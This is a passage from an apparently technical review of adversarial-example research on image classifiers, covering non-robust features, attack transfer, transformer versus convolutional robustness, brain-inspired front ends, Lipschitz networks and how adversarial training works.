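The starting picture in step 3 is unrelated to the label, so any features in it that the robust network doesn't use should be useless for predicting the label. Ilyas and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 on the rebuilt pictures with the ordinary loss and tested it on the original test pictures. As a control, they rebuilt the pictures with an ordinary network instead of the robust one.

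| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, changes up to 0.25 | Robust accuracy, changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, pictures rebuilt with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, pictures rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Networks with the same architecture and loss formula had a robust accuracy against the smaller changes of 4.5% when trained on one set of pictures and 48.2% when trained on another. The results were similar when the new network had a different architecture from the network used to rebuild the pictures. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the same team treats these results as a counterexample to any claim that a standard component, such as the ResNet architecture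 or stochastic gradient descent, produces vulnerability regardless of the data.

The counterexample is only partial, since the new network was much less robust than the adversarially trained one. The rebuilt pictures also came from a network trained on the robust objective, so they may have carried over some of that objective's effect.

### Wrong labels that teach the right answers

In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues kept only the fragile patterns. For each training picture, they chose a wrong category, made a change of length at most 0.5 so that an ordinary ResNet-50 assigned the picture to that category, and labelled it with that category. To a person, every picture in the new training set looks unchanged and mislabelled. The researchers then trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

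When they chose the wrong categories at random, the new network got 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures right, where guessing would give 10%. On a set of larger photographs in nine animal categories, it got 87.9% right.

In a harder version of the experiment, every category's label is replaced by the next one in a fixed order, so all birds are labeled "cat". A network that learned what people see in these pictures would call every bird in the test set a cat, but the new network gave the correct answer for 43.7% of the test pictures and the shifted answer for 16.2%. When Ilyas and colleagues made the changes with a robust network, which small changes rarely fool, the new network gave the correct answer for 5.8% and the shifted answer for 65.5%. The small changes made with the ordinary network therefore carried real information about the categories, and the new network relied on it more than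 on the visible animal or vehicle.

The journal Distill invited other researchers to check these results and published their comments with the team's answers. According to the journal's overview, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), two of these researchers, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, began as sceptics and independently reproduced the experiment that used wrong labels.

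In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found a flaw in the version with random labels. A small change to a picture can leave a faint trace of a robust feature, such as a slight overall tint, and even that trace helps a network learn when the visible content is unrelated to the label. Goh trained a linear classifier that could use only ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the random-label pictures but only 6.8%, worse than guessing, after training on the fixed-order pictures. The 43.7% result is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3% result.

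### Attacks that transfer between designs

If fragile patterns belong to the data, networks with different architectures should learn many of the same ones, and an attack on one network should often work on another. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-order pictures made with the ResNet-50. The more accurate an architecture was on the normal test set after this training, the more often pictures altered to fool the ResNet-50 also fooled an ordinarily trained network of that architecture.

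The test covered only five designs, and one of them, an older convolutional network called VGG, lagged far behind the others. Nakano (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, points out that the test measures how well each design learns the ResNet-50's fragile patterns, not fragile patterns in general. Nakano also cites findings that VGG networks are only slightly more robust than ResNets. VGG probably learns other fragile patterns from the same data, which would mean that a network's design affects which patterns it learns even if it doesn't prevent fragility.

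The test also predates vision transformers, which differ more from convolutional networks than convolutional networks do from each other. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks transferred strongly within a family of architectures but weakly from convolutional networks to vision transformers.

How well adversarial examples transfer between networks also depends on the attack. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) used an attack that transfers between convolutional networks and transformers much better than projected gradient descent does. They adversarially trained 36 networks of these two kinds and compared them with ordinarily trained versions of the same designs. For the main transfer test, they changed the pixel values of 2,000 photographs by up to 16 out of 255 to fool one of eight smaller networks,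 then tested sixteen larger ones on the altered photographs. The table gives the average accuracy of the larger networks, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

| Network used to make the attack | Accuracy of ordinarily trained targets | Accuracy of adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinarily trained | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

The same adversarially trained targets had an accuracy of 48.1% or 13.2%, depending on how the attacker's network had been trained. Attacks made with adversarially trained networks also transferred better between convolutional networks and transformers, in both directions.

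*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that two classifiers were sensitive to similar changes if both had been adversarially trained, even when their architectures differed. If at least one had ordinary training, the similarity was close to zero and attacks transferred weakly between them.

These results complicate the argument from transfer. Adversarial training is meant to stop networks from using fragile patterns, yet adversarially trained networks share more of their remaining weaknesses. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads different networks to similar robust features, which a strong enough attack can exploit in all of them. Transfer between architectures shows that a weakness isn't specific to one of them, but the shared cause can be the training objective as well as the training images.

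### Adversarial examples that belong to one network

Nakkiran showed that attackers can also find adversarial examples that contain no useful feature. The attacker uses a target network and ten others that have the same design and training data but different random starting weights. The attacker then changes a picture to lower the sum of two losses, one that is small when the target network gives the chosen wrong answer and one that is small when the other ten give the right answer. The changed picture should exploit a quirk that only the target network has.

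On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 steps out of 255, this attack fooled the target network 98.6% of the time. A newly trained network gave the same wrong answer for only 0.8% of the altered pictures, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-order experiment with these pictures. The network trained on them gave the correct answer for 2.5% of test pictures and the shifted answer for 75.9%, so it had learned the visible content and nothing useful from the changes. Nakkiran calls such examples "bugs", meaning faults of a particular classifier.

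In a second demonstration, Nakkiran constructed data that have no fragile features under any reasonable definition. The pictures are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can separate the two classes robustly. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these pictures was also robust after one pass through the training set. But once it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a shift of 0.01 per pixel value changed its prediction on almost every test picture. Fitting noisy labels, which Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness also assumes, was enough to create the vulnerability.

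The original team, Engstrom and colleagues, accepted both results in *Discussion and Author Responses*. They say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples are features, or that the data are the only cause, and they add that some fragile features may be learnable only by certain architectures. They claim that removing bugs won't remove adversarial examples, because standard attacks also exploit useful features. Nakkiran's results don't contradict that claim.

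Wallace (2019) raised another objection in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*. Wallace trained a network briefly, had it label the CIFAR-10 training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled pictures still reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels pass on information about the network that produced them, so learning from wrong labels doesn't require adversarial changes. Nakkiran's altered pictures help to answer this objection, because they also carry labels that a trained network assigned to them, yet they teach a new network nothing about the correct categories. A trained network's labels are therefore not enough unless they come from patterns that also predict the correct labels on ordinary pictures.

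### How many attacks use features, and how many use bugs

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measure this distinction in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. For each network they attack, they train four more with the same design, data and training method but different starting weights. They average the four networks' predictions for the original picture and for the altered one, then divide the distance between the two averages by the typical distance between unaltered pictures from the two categories involved.

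A value near 1 means that the attack makes as much difference to the other networks as replacing, say, a real bird with a real cat, so it has changed features that all of them use. A value near 0 means that it makes almost no difference to them, so the attack exploits a bug. In the next table, the first number in each cell is robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the second is the share of successful attacks with a value below 0.10. All the networks are ResNet-50s, and Crawford and colleagues made their own version of the rebuilt pictures.

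| Largest change per colour value | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Ordinary training on rebuilt pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5%, 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7%, 39.6% | – | 42.2%, 40.3% |
| 5/255 | 0.7%, 14.5% | 78.8%, 42.8% | 9.3%, 30.9% |
| 8/255 | 0.7%, 0.2% | 61.6%, 36.6% | 2.0%, 9.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 14.2%, 24.5% | – |
| 32/255 | – | 1.4%, 3.5% | – |

In the ordinary network, most successful attacks with the smallest changes used bugs, while nearly all successful attacks at 8/255 changed shared features. The adversarially trained network showed the same shift at much larger changes. The shares depend on the cut-off. For the ordinary network at 1/255, the share of bugs falls from 64.3% to 23.1% when the cut-off is lowered from 0.10 to 0.01. Crawford and colleagues think the two types probably form a continuum.

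The shares also cover only what a standard attack finds. With changes of size 8/255, a standard attack produced almost no bugs, but Nakkiran's attack, which searches for bugs, succeeded 98.6% of the time. An ordinary network has both kinds of weakness, so an attacker could still use one if the other were removed.

Bugs depend partly on how the network is trained. Crawford and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. At a perturbation size of 1/255, the share of bugs fell from 64.3% to 27.8%, and robust accuracy rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. The features were as fragile as before, since an attacker still needed a change of average length 0.38 to alter them. Adversarial training raised that length to 1.61.

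The four comparison networks have the same design as the attacked network, so a weakness that every ResNet-50 has because of its layers would be counted as a feature of the data. Separating the effects of architecture from those of data would require comparison networks of other designs.

### The rebuilt pictures, tested again

Crawford and colleagues' results also change how Ilyas and colleagues' first experiment should be interpreted. Training on the rebuilt pictures still helped against small changes. At 3/255, robust accuracy was 42.2%, compared with 3.7% after ordinary training on the original pictures. But at 8/255 it was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. The 8/255 test is harder than the original one, because changing every value by 8/255 produces a change with a total length of about 1.7, more than three times the largest that Ilyas and colleagues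 allowed.

The network trained on the rebuilt pictures learned fragile features, even though the pictures were supposed to contain none. In the table, fewer than 10% of the successful attacks on that network at 8/255 used bugs, and the others changed features. This is evidence against the explanation that the rebuilt pictures contain only robust features but leave the network with bugs. Crawford and colleagues checked whether the network had learned fragile features by using it to rebuild the pictures once more. The new pictures looked much more like those made with an ordinary network than like those made with a robust one.

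Crawford and colleagues' explanation is that robust features consist partly of many fragile ones. The outline of a wing, for example, might contain many faint local cues, each of which predicts "bird" by itself. A picture with the whole outline also contains these cues, so a network trained in the ordinary way can learn to use them. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the features depend on both the data set and how the network processes its input. This is close to Nakkiran's objection to the original definition.

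Others have tried to get robustness by designing the training images. *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (2022) reports that networks trained on such optimised images resisted gradient-based attacks very well, but only because their gradients had nearly vanished, a form of gradient masking. Nobody has yet made a training set on which ordinary training produces as much robustness as adversarial training.

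### The same pictures under a different loss

Ilyas and colleagues' experiments hold the network's design and the loss formula fixed, so a change in robustness must come from the pictures. But every network was trained to predict labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the fragile patterns remain useful when the loss changes. They used robust and ordinary classifiers to rebuild pictures, then trained networks on those pictures with three methods that don't use labels. One of these, contrastive learning, trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture. The other two train it to fill in hidden patches or to remove added noise. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on each network's outputs to measure how much the network had learned about the categories.

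On CIFAR-10, training on the pictures made with a robust classifier gave at least 79% of the accuracy that the same method achieved with the original pictures, whichever loss was used. For the pictures made with an ordinary classifier, the figure fell to 31% under the least favourable loss. The two sets had been about equally useful in Ilyas and colleagues' tests, where all training used labels. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that the fragile patterns are shortcuts for one type of training rather than general information about the pictures. They had extracted those patterns from networks trained with labels, which might have favoured that type of training, but patterns extracted from networks trained in other ways transferred just as poorly.

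Adversarial examples transferred well between three convolutional architectures trained with labels, but poorly between a ResNet-50 trained with labels and another trained by contrastive learning. In this comparison, the loss mattered more than the architecture for whether two networks shared a weakness, though the three architectures were all convolutional.

An experiment that changes only the training images can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the loss. Ilyas and colleagues' paper includes an artificial example with two groups of points that a classifier could separate both perfectly and robustly. Training on any standard loss produces a boundary that is accurate but fragile, because the boundary relies on a predictive feature that an attacker can reverse. Training on the worst-case loss produces the robust boundary. The data contain the fragile feature in both cases,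 and the loss determines whether the classifier uses it.

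## Experiments that change the network of image classifiers

If ordinary training teaches networks to use fragile patterns in the data, a network that is bad at learning those patterns might be harder to fool, even with the same data and loss. Researchers have looked for such a network among vision transformers, networks modeled on the visual cortex, and networks whose layers have a fixed upper limit on their sensitivity. Most experiments use ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories.

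### Why researchers expected transformers to resist attack

A convolutional layer combines neighbouring pixels, so it readily detects fine detail such as edges and textures. This detail has a high spatial frequency, meaning that brightness changes over a few pixels. It can predict the label even when people barely notice it, which makes it a likely source of non-robust features. A vision transformer can combine patches from the whole picture in every layer. Shao, Shi and colleagues found signs that it learns fewer high-frequency patterns than a convolutional network does (*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, 2021).

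In one experiment, researchers computed an ordinary attack, then kept only the high-frequency or only the low-frequency part of the change. As the limit on the size of the attack rose from 0.001 to 0.01, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, a ResNet-50's accuracy on images with the high-frequency changes fell from 47.7% to 3.3%. The accuracy of ViT-B/16, a standard transformer, fell from 66.3% to 33.4%. With the low-frequency changes, each network's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points.

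Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, suggested that convolutional networks may also be more vulnerable because they apply the same filter at every position, and so recognise a pattern wherever it appears. They trained three networks of similar size to tell apart two pictures, one with a vertical stripe in the centre and one with a horizontal stripe. The attack on the convolutional network needed a change with a total length of 12.6, and it added stripes all over the picture. The attack on a fully connected network needed a change of 25.1, mostly a single stripe in the centre, and the attack on a transformer needed 27.8. The experiment used only two pictures, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't establish it, and Benz and colleagues themselves call the link vague.

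Shao and colleagues then ran AutoAttack on publicly available networks, whose designers had each used their own training methods. The table shows some of the results.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, limit 0.001 | Limit 0.003 | Limit 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 (transformer) | 77.6% | 48.1% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 75.7% | 39.8% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware training | 76.7% | 59.8% | 26.0% | 0.1% |
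| Swin-S (transformer with local windows) | 81.8% | 7.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| ResNet50-32x4d (convolutional) | 77.6% | 13.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| ConvNeXt-S (newer convolutional design) | 82.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The plain transformers have a large lead at the smallest limit, 0.001, but that is only about a quarter of one step on the usual 255-step scale. Ordinary image files store whole steps, so they couldn't record such a change. At 0.01, or about two and a half steps, the lead almost disappears.

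The differences among transformers are also large. Swin-S, which restricts attention to small windows, did worse than the ResNet. Sharpness-aware minimisation, the training method that also helped in Crawford and colleagues' experiments, raised ViT-B/16 from 39.8% to 59.8%, although the model trained this way skipped the usual pretraining on 14 million pictures. Pretraining alone doesn't seem to explain the transformers' lead, because a ResNet-50 pretrained on 940 million pictures reached only 8.1%.

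Benz and colleagues found the same pattern with a different attack. With changes of up to 0.3 steps, the attack success rate was 63.6% for ViT-B/16 and 86.3% for a ResNet-50. With changes of up to 3 steps, the rates were 99.9% and 100%. They warned that publicly available networks differ in so many ways that isolating the effect of architecture is nearly impossible.

### A matched pair

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, tried to isolate the effect of architecture. They objected that earlier studies had compared a transformer with 86 million weights to a ResNet-50 with 25 million, and had trained the two differently. They trained both DeiT-S (a transformer with 22 million weights) and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 passes through the data. Their accuracy on ordinary images was almost equal, at 76.8% and 76.9%.

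After this ordinary training, the transformer had a robust accuracy of 22.1% under AutoAttack at a limit of 0.001, compared with 17.8% for the other network. At 4/255, the usual limit for ImageNet, both had 0%. Bai and colleagues then trained both networks adversarially against changes of up to 4/255 so that there would be some robustness to compare.

| Adversarially trained network | Ordinary accuracy | 100-step projected gradient descent | AutoAttack |
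|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S with GELU | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

GELU is a smooth version of ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero. Transformers normally use GELU, and the gap disappeared once the ResNet-50 used it too. Bai and colleagues describe GELU as part of the transformers' "training recipe", but an activation function is a component of the network, so they closed the gap by changing the architecture. The result is good evidence that the transformer's greater robustness didn't come from attention. It also means that a small design detail can make a difference of nine percentage points when the training objective is robust.

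The two networks could not share every other setting. The ResNet-50's training collapsed with AdamW, the transformer's optimiser, and became unstable with the transformer's strong data augmentation, which randomly distorts and mixes the training pictures. The transformer, DeiT-S, reached only about 4% robust accuracy against a short attack until Bai and colleagues introduced the augmentation gradually, which raised it to 44%. With the ResNet-50's settings, DeiT-S's accuracy against the 100-step attack was 8.4 points lower. The final comparison is therefore between networks of equal size, each trained with settings that suited it.

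In another test, the attacker covered up to 10% of a picture with four textured patches. After ordinary training, DeiT-S classified 47.7% of these pictures correctly, and the ResNet-50 19.7%. This time the gap came from the training pictures. CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another, raised the ResNet-50's accuracy to 49.1%. Adding random distortions raised it to 52.4%.

DeiT-S stayed ahead of the ResNet-50 on pictures that were unusual for reasons other than an attack. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult real photographs, DeiT-S got 12.2% right and the ResNet-50 got 3.2%. The best training settings Bai and colleagues found for the ResNet-50 raised its score only to 6.3%. They also trained each network to imitate the other's outputs. The ResNet-50 that imitated a DeiT-S got 5.2%, while the DeiT-S that imitated a ResNet-50 got 10.9%, more than twice its teacher's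 4.5%. Architecture therefore affected accuracy on unusual photographs even where it made no difference under attack, so accuracy on one kind of difficult picture is a poor predictor of accuracy on the other.

### Why another matched study disagreed

Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) compared 49 architectures in their benchmark, *RobustART*, and reached nearly the opposite conclusions. Transformers did better than convolutional networks under attack but worse on naturally difficult pictures. They trained every network for 100 passes through the training data with the same light augmentation. Only the optimiser differed, because transformers fail to train with the one that suits convolutional networks.

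The two studies' results on attacks conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Tang and colleagues ranked networks with ordinary training, using changes of up to 0.5/255. Bai and colleagues' transformer was also ahead after ordinary training when the changes were tiny, and they found a tie when the networks were adversarially trained and the changes were 4/255. In RobustART, ViT-B/16 resisted 22.3% of the smallest attacks, but only 0.06% at 2/255 and none at 8/255.

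The ranking of the architectures depended on the size of the changes to the image and on the attack. Under projected gradient descent, a DeiT transformer was more robust than ResNeXt, a relative of ResNet, at 0.5/255 but less robust at 2/255. ViT was more robust than ResNet under AutoAttack but less robust under a single gradient step. AutoAttack is much stronger, so its result is the better guide to robustness.

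The measure may also have favoured the transformers. Tang and colleagues score robustness as one minus the attack success rate, which normally leaves out pictures that a network gets wrong without an attack. With the light augmentation, ViT-B/16 had an ordinary accuracy of 66.7%, compared with 76.3% for a ResNet-50. If the score leaves out those errors, ViT-B/16's 22.3% corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 15%.

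The low ordinary accuracy suggests that the shared settings suited transformers badly, which would explain the disagreement over naturally difficult pictures. On RobustART's score for resistance to blur, noise, snow and similar corruptions, ViT-B/16 got 29.9 and the ResNet-50 got 41.4. After both were pretrained on a larger set of pictures, the transformer rose to 50.2, overtaking the ResNet-50, which rose only to 42.7. Shao and colleagues had made this objection to Bai and colleagues' approach, arguing that a shared recipe can favour some networks. They preferred to compare networks that their designers had tuned separately, but those also differ in data and training length. Neither kind of comparison isolates architecture completely.

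The results also depend on which networks are compared. Bai and colleagues' attack results come from one pair of networks, while Tang and colleagues grouped many designs into families. In RobustART, Swin transformers, which use local windows as convolutional networks do, behaved more like convolutional networks. Knowing that a network is a transformer is therefore not enough to predict how robust it will be.

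All these attacks change pixel values directly, which may put convolutional networks at a disadvantage. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2022) treated a picture as a sum of waves and let the attacker change each wave's strength or shift its position. They compared publicly available networks at equal loss of picture quality. Changing pixels was the most effective attack on two ResNets, but shifting the waves was most effective on ViT and Swin transformers. When the attacks were strong enough to succeed on most pictures, transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets to pixel changes but more vulnerable to both kinds of wave change. The type of weakness also depended partly on training. A DeiT-S that had learned partly by imitating a convolutional network was most vulnerable to pixel changes, like a ResNet, while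 a DeiT-S without that training was more vulnerable to shifted waves.

### Newer designs

Since 2021, newer convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt have used GELU, larger filters and other features borrowed from transformers, which changes the comparison between the two. The largest recent comparison, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), adapted 40 pretrained networks with between 5 and 90 million weights to six small image datasets. It used two robust losses and three ways of updating the weights, and tuned the settings separately for each of the 1,440 combinations. It tested the networks on unaltered images, on images with common corruptions, and against AutoAttack with three different limits on how each image could be changed.

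With full training, convolutional networks came first on all six collections. The best overall was a ConvNeXt, followed by two hybrids that combine convolution with attention. Among the smallest networks, hybrids did best. These rankings combine all five kinds of test, and the networks were pretrained differently, so the rankings don't measure the effect of convolution alone. But they are hard to reconcile with a general advantage for transformers.

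As in Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' experiment, how well a loss worked also depended on the architecture. One of the two losses, TRADES, penalises the difference between a network's outputs for the original and the attacked picture. Convolutional and hybrid networks did better with TRADES than with standard adversarial training, while attention-based networks did about equally well with both.

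*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that a large ConvNeXt with 198 million weights has, after adversarial training, an ordinary accuracy of 78.8% and a robust accuracy of 60.1% under AutoAttack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The robust accuracy is far above the 35.5% that Bai and colleagues' two networks reached in 2021, but size, training length and augmentation changed along with the design. The study also includes a ResNet-101, but its training schedule was shorter than that of the ConvNeXt and transformers, so comparing their scores would again mix the effects of architecture and training.

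Researchers have made less progress explaining the differences between the two families than measuring them. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that studies comparing the two mostly report differences in performance and don't analyse what attention does during adversarial training.

### Wiring and size under ordinary training

A cleaner test of architecture uses small networks that can all be trained the same way. In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) evaluated all 6,466 distinct networks in a standard collection. Each network repeats a small block with six connections, and each connection is one of five operations, such as a convolution, an average over neighbouring values, or no link. All the networks had the same ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Among networks with the same number of weights, mean robust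 accuracy ranged from 20% to 41%.

The wiring alone can therefore double the score, which is the clearest evidence that architecture affects vulnerability under ordinary training. But the scores are averages over attacks of very different strengths, many of which allowed changes of less than 1/255. A network with a mean of 41% may therefore have almost no resistance at the usual limit of 8/255. Jung and colleagues also found that a network's sensitivity to tiny input changes, calculated from its gradients, predicted its ranking well for small attacks but not for larger ones.

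Larger networks also tend to be slightly more robust after ordinary training. *On Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compared five families of networks on ImageNet. In four, whose largest members had about 26 million weights, robust accuracy rose with size. In the fifth, EfficientNet, it rose up to about 20 million weights and then fell. Tang and colleagues also found that larger networks were more robust in most families, but not in some lightweight ones, and that EfficientNets became less robust as they grew.

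They suspected that the cause was input image size, since larger EfficientNets take larger images. To test this, they drew networks from three larger ones and varied the image size while holding the other design factors fixed. Robustness fell as the images grew, which agrees with the resolution experiment by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues.

The evidence on whether larger transformers are more robust is mixed. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the larger ViT and the larger ResNet were more robust than their smaller versions under every type of attack. In Shao and colleagues' tests, transformers with 49, 87 and 304 million weights had robust accuracies of 48.1%, 39.8% and 46.6% at a perturbation limit of 0.001, and all three had 0% at 0.01. As in Frei and colleagues' proofs, extra size alone did not make a network robust.

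### Shape instead of texture

Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture, while people rely more on shape. A network that relied on shape might be harder to fool, since an attacker can alter fine texture with small changes but can't easily turn the outline of a cat into that of a truck. Stylized-ImageNet is a version of ImageNet that removes the original local textures from each picture but keeps the overall shapes. It can be used to test whether a network relies on texture or shape, and to train it to rely on shape.

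Bai and colleagues' results give indirect evidence against the idea that using shape more makes a classifier more robust. Their ordinarily trained DeiT-S classified 13.0% of the Stylized-ImageNet pictures correctly and their ResNet-50 classified 8.3%, so the transformer was better at using shape. Both still had 0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Resistance to patches didn't follow the use of shape either. The combination of CutMix and random distortions that made the ResNet-50 most resistant to patches gave it a Stylized-ImageNet score of 7.1%, the lowest of all the augmentations they tried.

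These networks differ in how well they use shape, but none was trained specifically to use it, and even the best score is low. A direct test would train one copy of a network on original pictures and another on restyled ones, then create new attacks against each. Training for shape may bring only a limited benefit, because if robust features consist partly of fragile ones, as Crawford and colleagues argue, a network can recognise shapes and still depend on cues an attacker can alter.

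### Front ends modelled on the visual cortex

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) noticed that convolutional networks with a layer that more closely resembles monkey V1 are harder to attack. So they replaced the first layers of ordinary networks with a fixed model of V1 and called the result VOneNet.

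*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes the model's three parts in detail. A bank of filters detects stripes of particular widths and directions, and the mix of filters is based on measurements of real neurons. Two types of simulated cell, 256 of each, then process the filters' outputs. Finally, the model adds random noise similar to that of neurons. Training adjusts only the layers after the front end.

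Dapello and colleagues reported better resistance to both attacks and ordinary corruptions, and found that all the parts contributed. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) compared filters drawn from the distribution found in real neurons with filters drawn uniformly from the same range. Matching real neurons affected robustness, but that line of work focuses more on noisy images than on attacks.

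Noise makes robust accuracy hard to measure, because each gradient the attacker computes is partly random. In the evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere, averaging over many draws of the noise was one of the steps that lowered the measured robust accuracy. An attack on a VOneNet also needs to average over the noise.

A front end can make a classifier look more robust than it is without adding any noise. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) placed a small trainable network in front of a frozen classifier. The combined network kept its accuracy on ordinary images and seemed extremely resistant to gradient attacks. This apparent resistance came from gradient masking, even though every component had well-defined gradients. According to the paper, packages like AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of such networks.

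Sometimes a defence's reported accuracy is too high to be possible, which shows that the test was flawed. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined a defence that reported nearly 40% accuracy when attackers could change every pixel value by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. With that limit, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could be that accurate. A numerically unstable calculation had disrupted the gradients and caused the false result.

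Other researchers train a network to imitate recordings from a monkey's brain while it learns to classify pictures. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), a survey, describes such work using recordings from V1 and a later visual area, and reports improved robustness. The architecture stays the same, but the recordings add a second term to the loss, so improved robustness in brain-like networks is not always evidence about architecture.

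### Networks with a fixed limit on sensitivity

A network is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than the Euclidean length of the change to its input. Designers can ensure this by restricting the weights of every layer and using an activation function that sorts pairs of values instead of setting negative ones to zero. If such a network has two categories, the sign of its output determines its answer, and no input change shorter than the output's absolute value can alter that answer. This guarantee holds against every attack, including adaptive ones, so gradient masking cannot inflate it.

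Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) showed in *Pay attention to your loss* that this architectural limit alone does not make a classifier robust. Suppose a network's output can change up to 1,000 times as fast as its input. Dividing the output by 1,000 makes the network 1-Lipschitz but changes none of its answers, so every adversarial example still works. The network's robustness guarantees cover only very small changes to the input. To show how little the limit restricts what a network can learn, Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network on pictures with random labels, and it fitted 99.96% of them.

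The loss decides how large the guarantees become. The standard loss for two categories is

loss = log(1 + e^(−τ·y·f(x))),

where y is the correct label, +1 or −1, and f(x) is the output. The constant τ, called the temperature, is normally 1. In an ordinary network it matters little, because the network can scale its outputs up or down. A 1-Lipschitz network can't scale them up freely, so τ determines which improvements the loss rewards.

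Suppose a classifier's output for the correct label is −0.1 on one picture, which it gets wrong, and 0.5 on another, which it gets right. Training could raise either output by 0.2. The table shows how much each change would lower the loss.

| Change in y·f(x) | Effect | Reduction in loss, τ = 1 | Reduction in loss, τ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.1 | corrects a wrong answer | 0.100 | 2.000 |
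| 0.5 to 0.7 | increases the guarantee of a right answer | 0.071 | 0.00004 |

At a temperature of 20, almost the only way to lower the loss is to correct mistakes, so training favours accuracy. At a temperature of 1, increasing the guarantee lowers the loss nearly as much as correcting a mistake. As the temperature approaches zero, minimising the loss becomes the same as maximising the average of y·f(x), which gives the largest average guarantee but can leave many answers wrong. Béthune and colleagues constructed cases in which the resulting classifier is barely better than guessing, even though the two categories don't overlap.

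Experiments on CIFAR-10 confirmed the effect in small 1-Lipschitz convolutional networks with 0.4 million weights. With the architecture fixed, changing the loss's temperature to raise ordinary accuracy lowered robust accuracy. Two other losses with adjustable constants produced similar tradeoffs. With well-chosen constants, such a network reached 88.2% ordinary accuracy, which suggests that these networks' reputation for low accuracy comes partly from the usual temperature of 1.

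Béthune and colleagues also proved that driving an ordinary network's loss to zero makes its maximum sensitivity grow without limit. They compare this to training a 1-Lipschitz network at an ever higher temperature, which optimizes for the number of correct answers and almost ignores the distance to the nearest mistake.

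## Experiments that change the training goal of image classifiers

Béthune and colleagues changed a constant in the loss but still averaged the loss over ordinary pictures. Adversarial training changes the objective more, because it averages the loss over pictures that an attacker has altered to make the loss as high as possible. If the ordinary objective is part of what makes networks fragile, a network of the same design should be much harder to fool after this training. Experiments confirm this, but the networks are still far from fully robust, and the gain is largest against the kind of attack used in training.

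### How adversarial training works

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a network by repeating these steps:

1. Take a batch of training pictures and shift each colour value by a random amount, up to 8 steps on the 255-step scale.
2. Compute whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the network's loss. Move every value 2 steps in the direction that increases it, then bring back any value that is more than 8 steps from the original.
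3. Do step 2 seven times in total.
4. Give the attacked pictures their correct labels, and adjust the weights slightly to lower the loss on them.
5. Take the next batch and attack the updated network from scratch.

Each weight update needs seven extra gradient calculations, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual.

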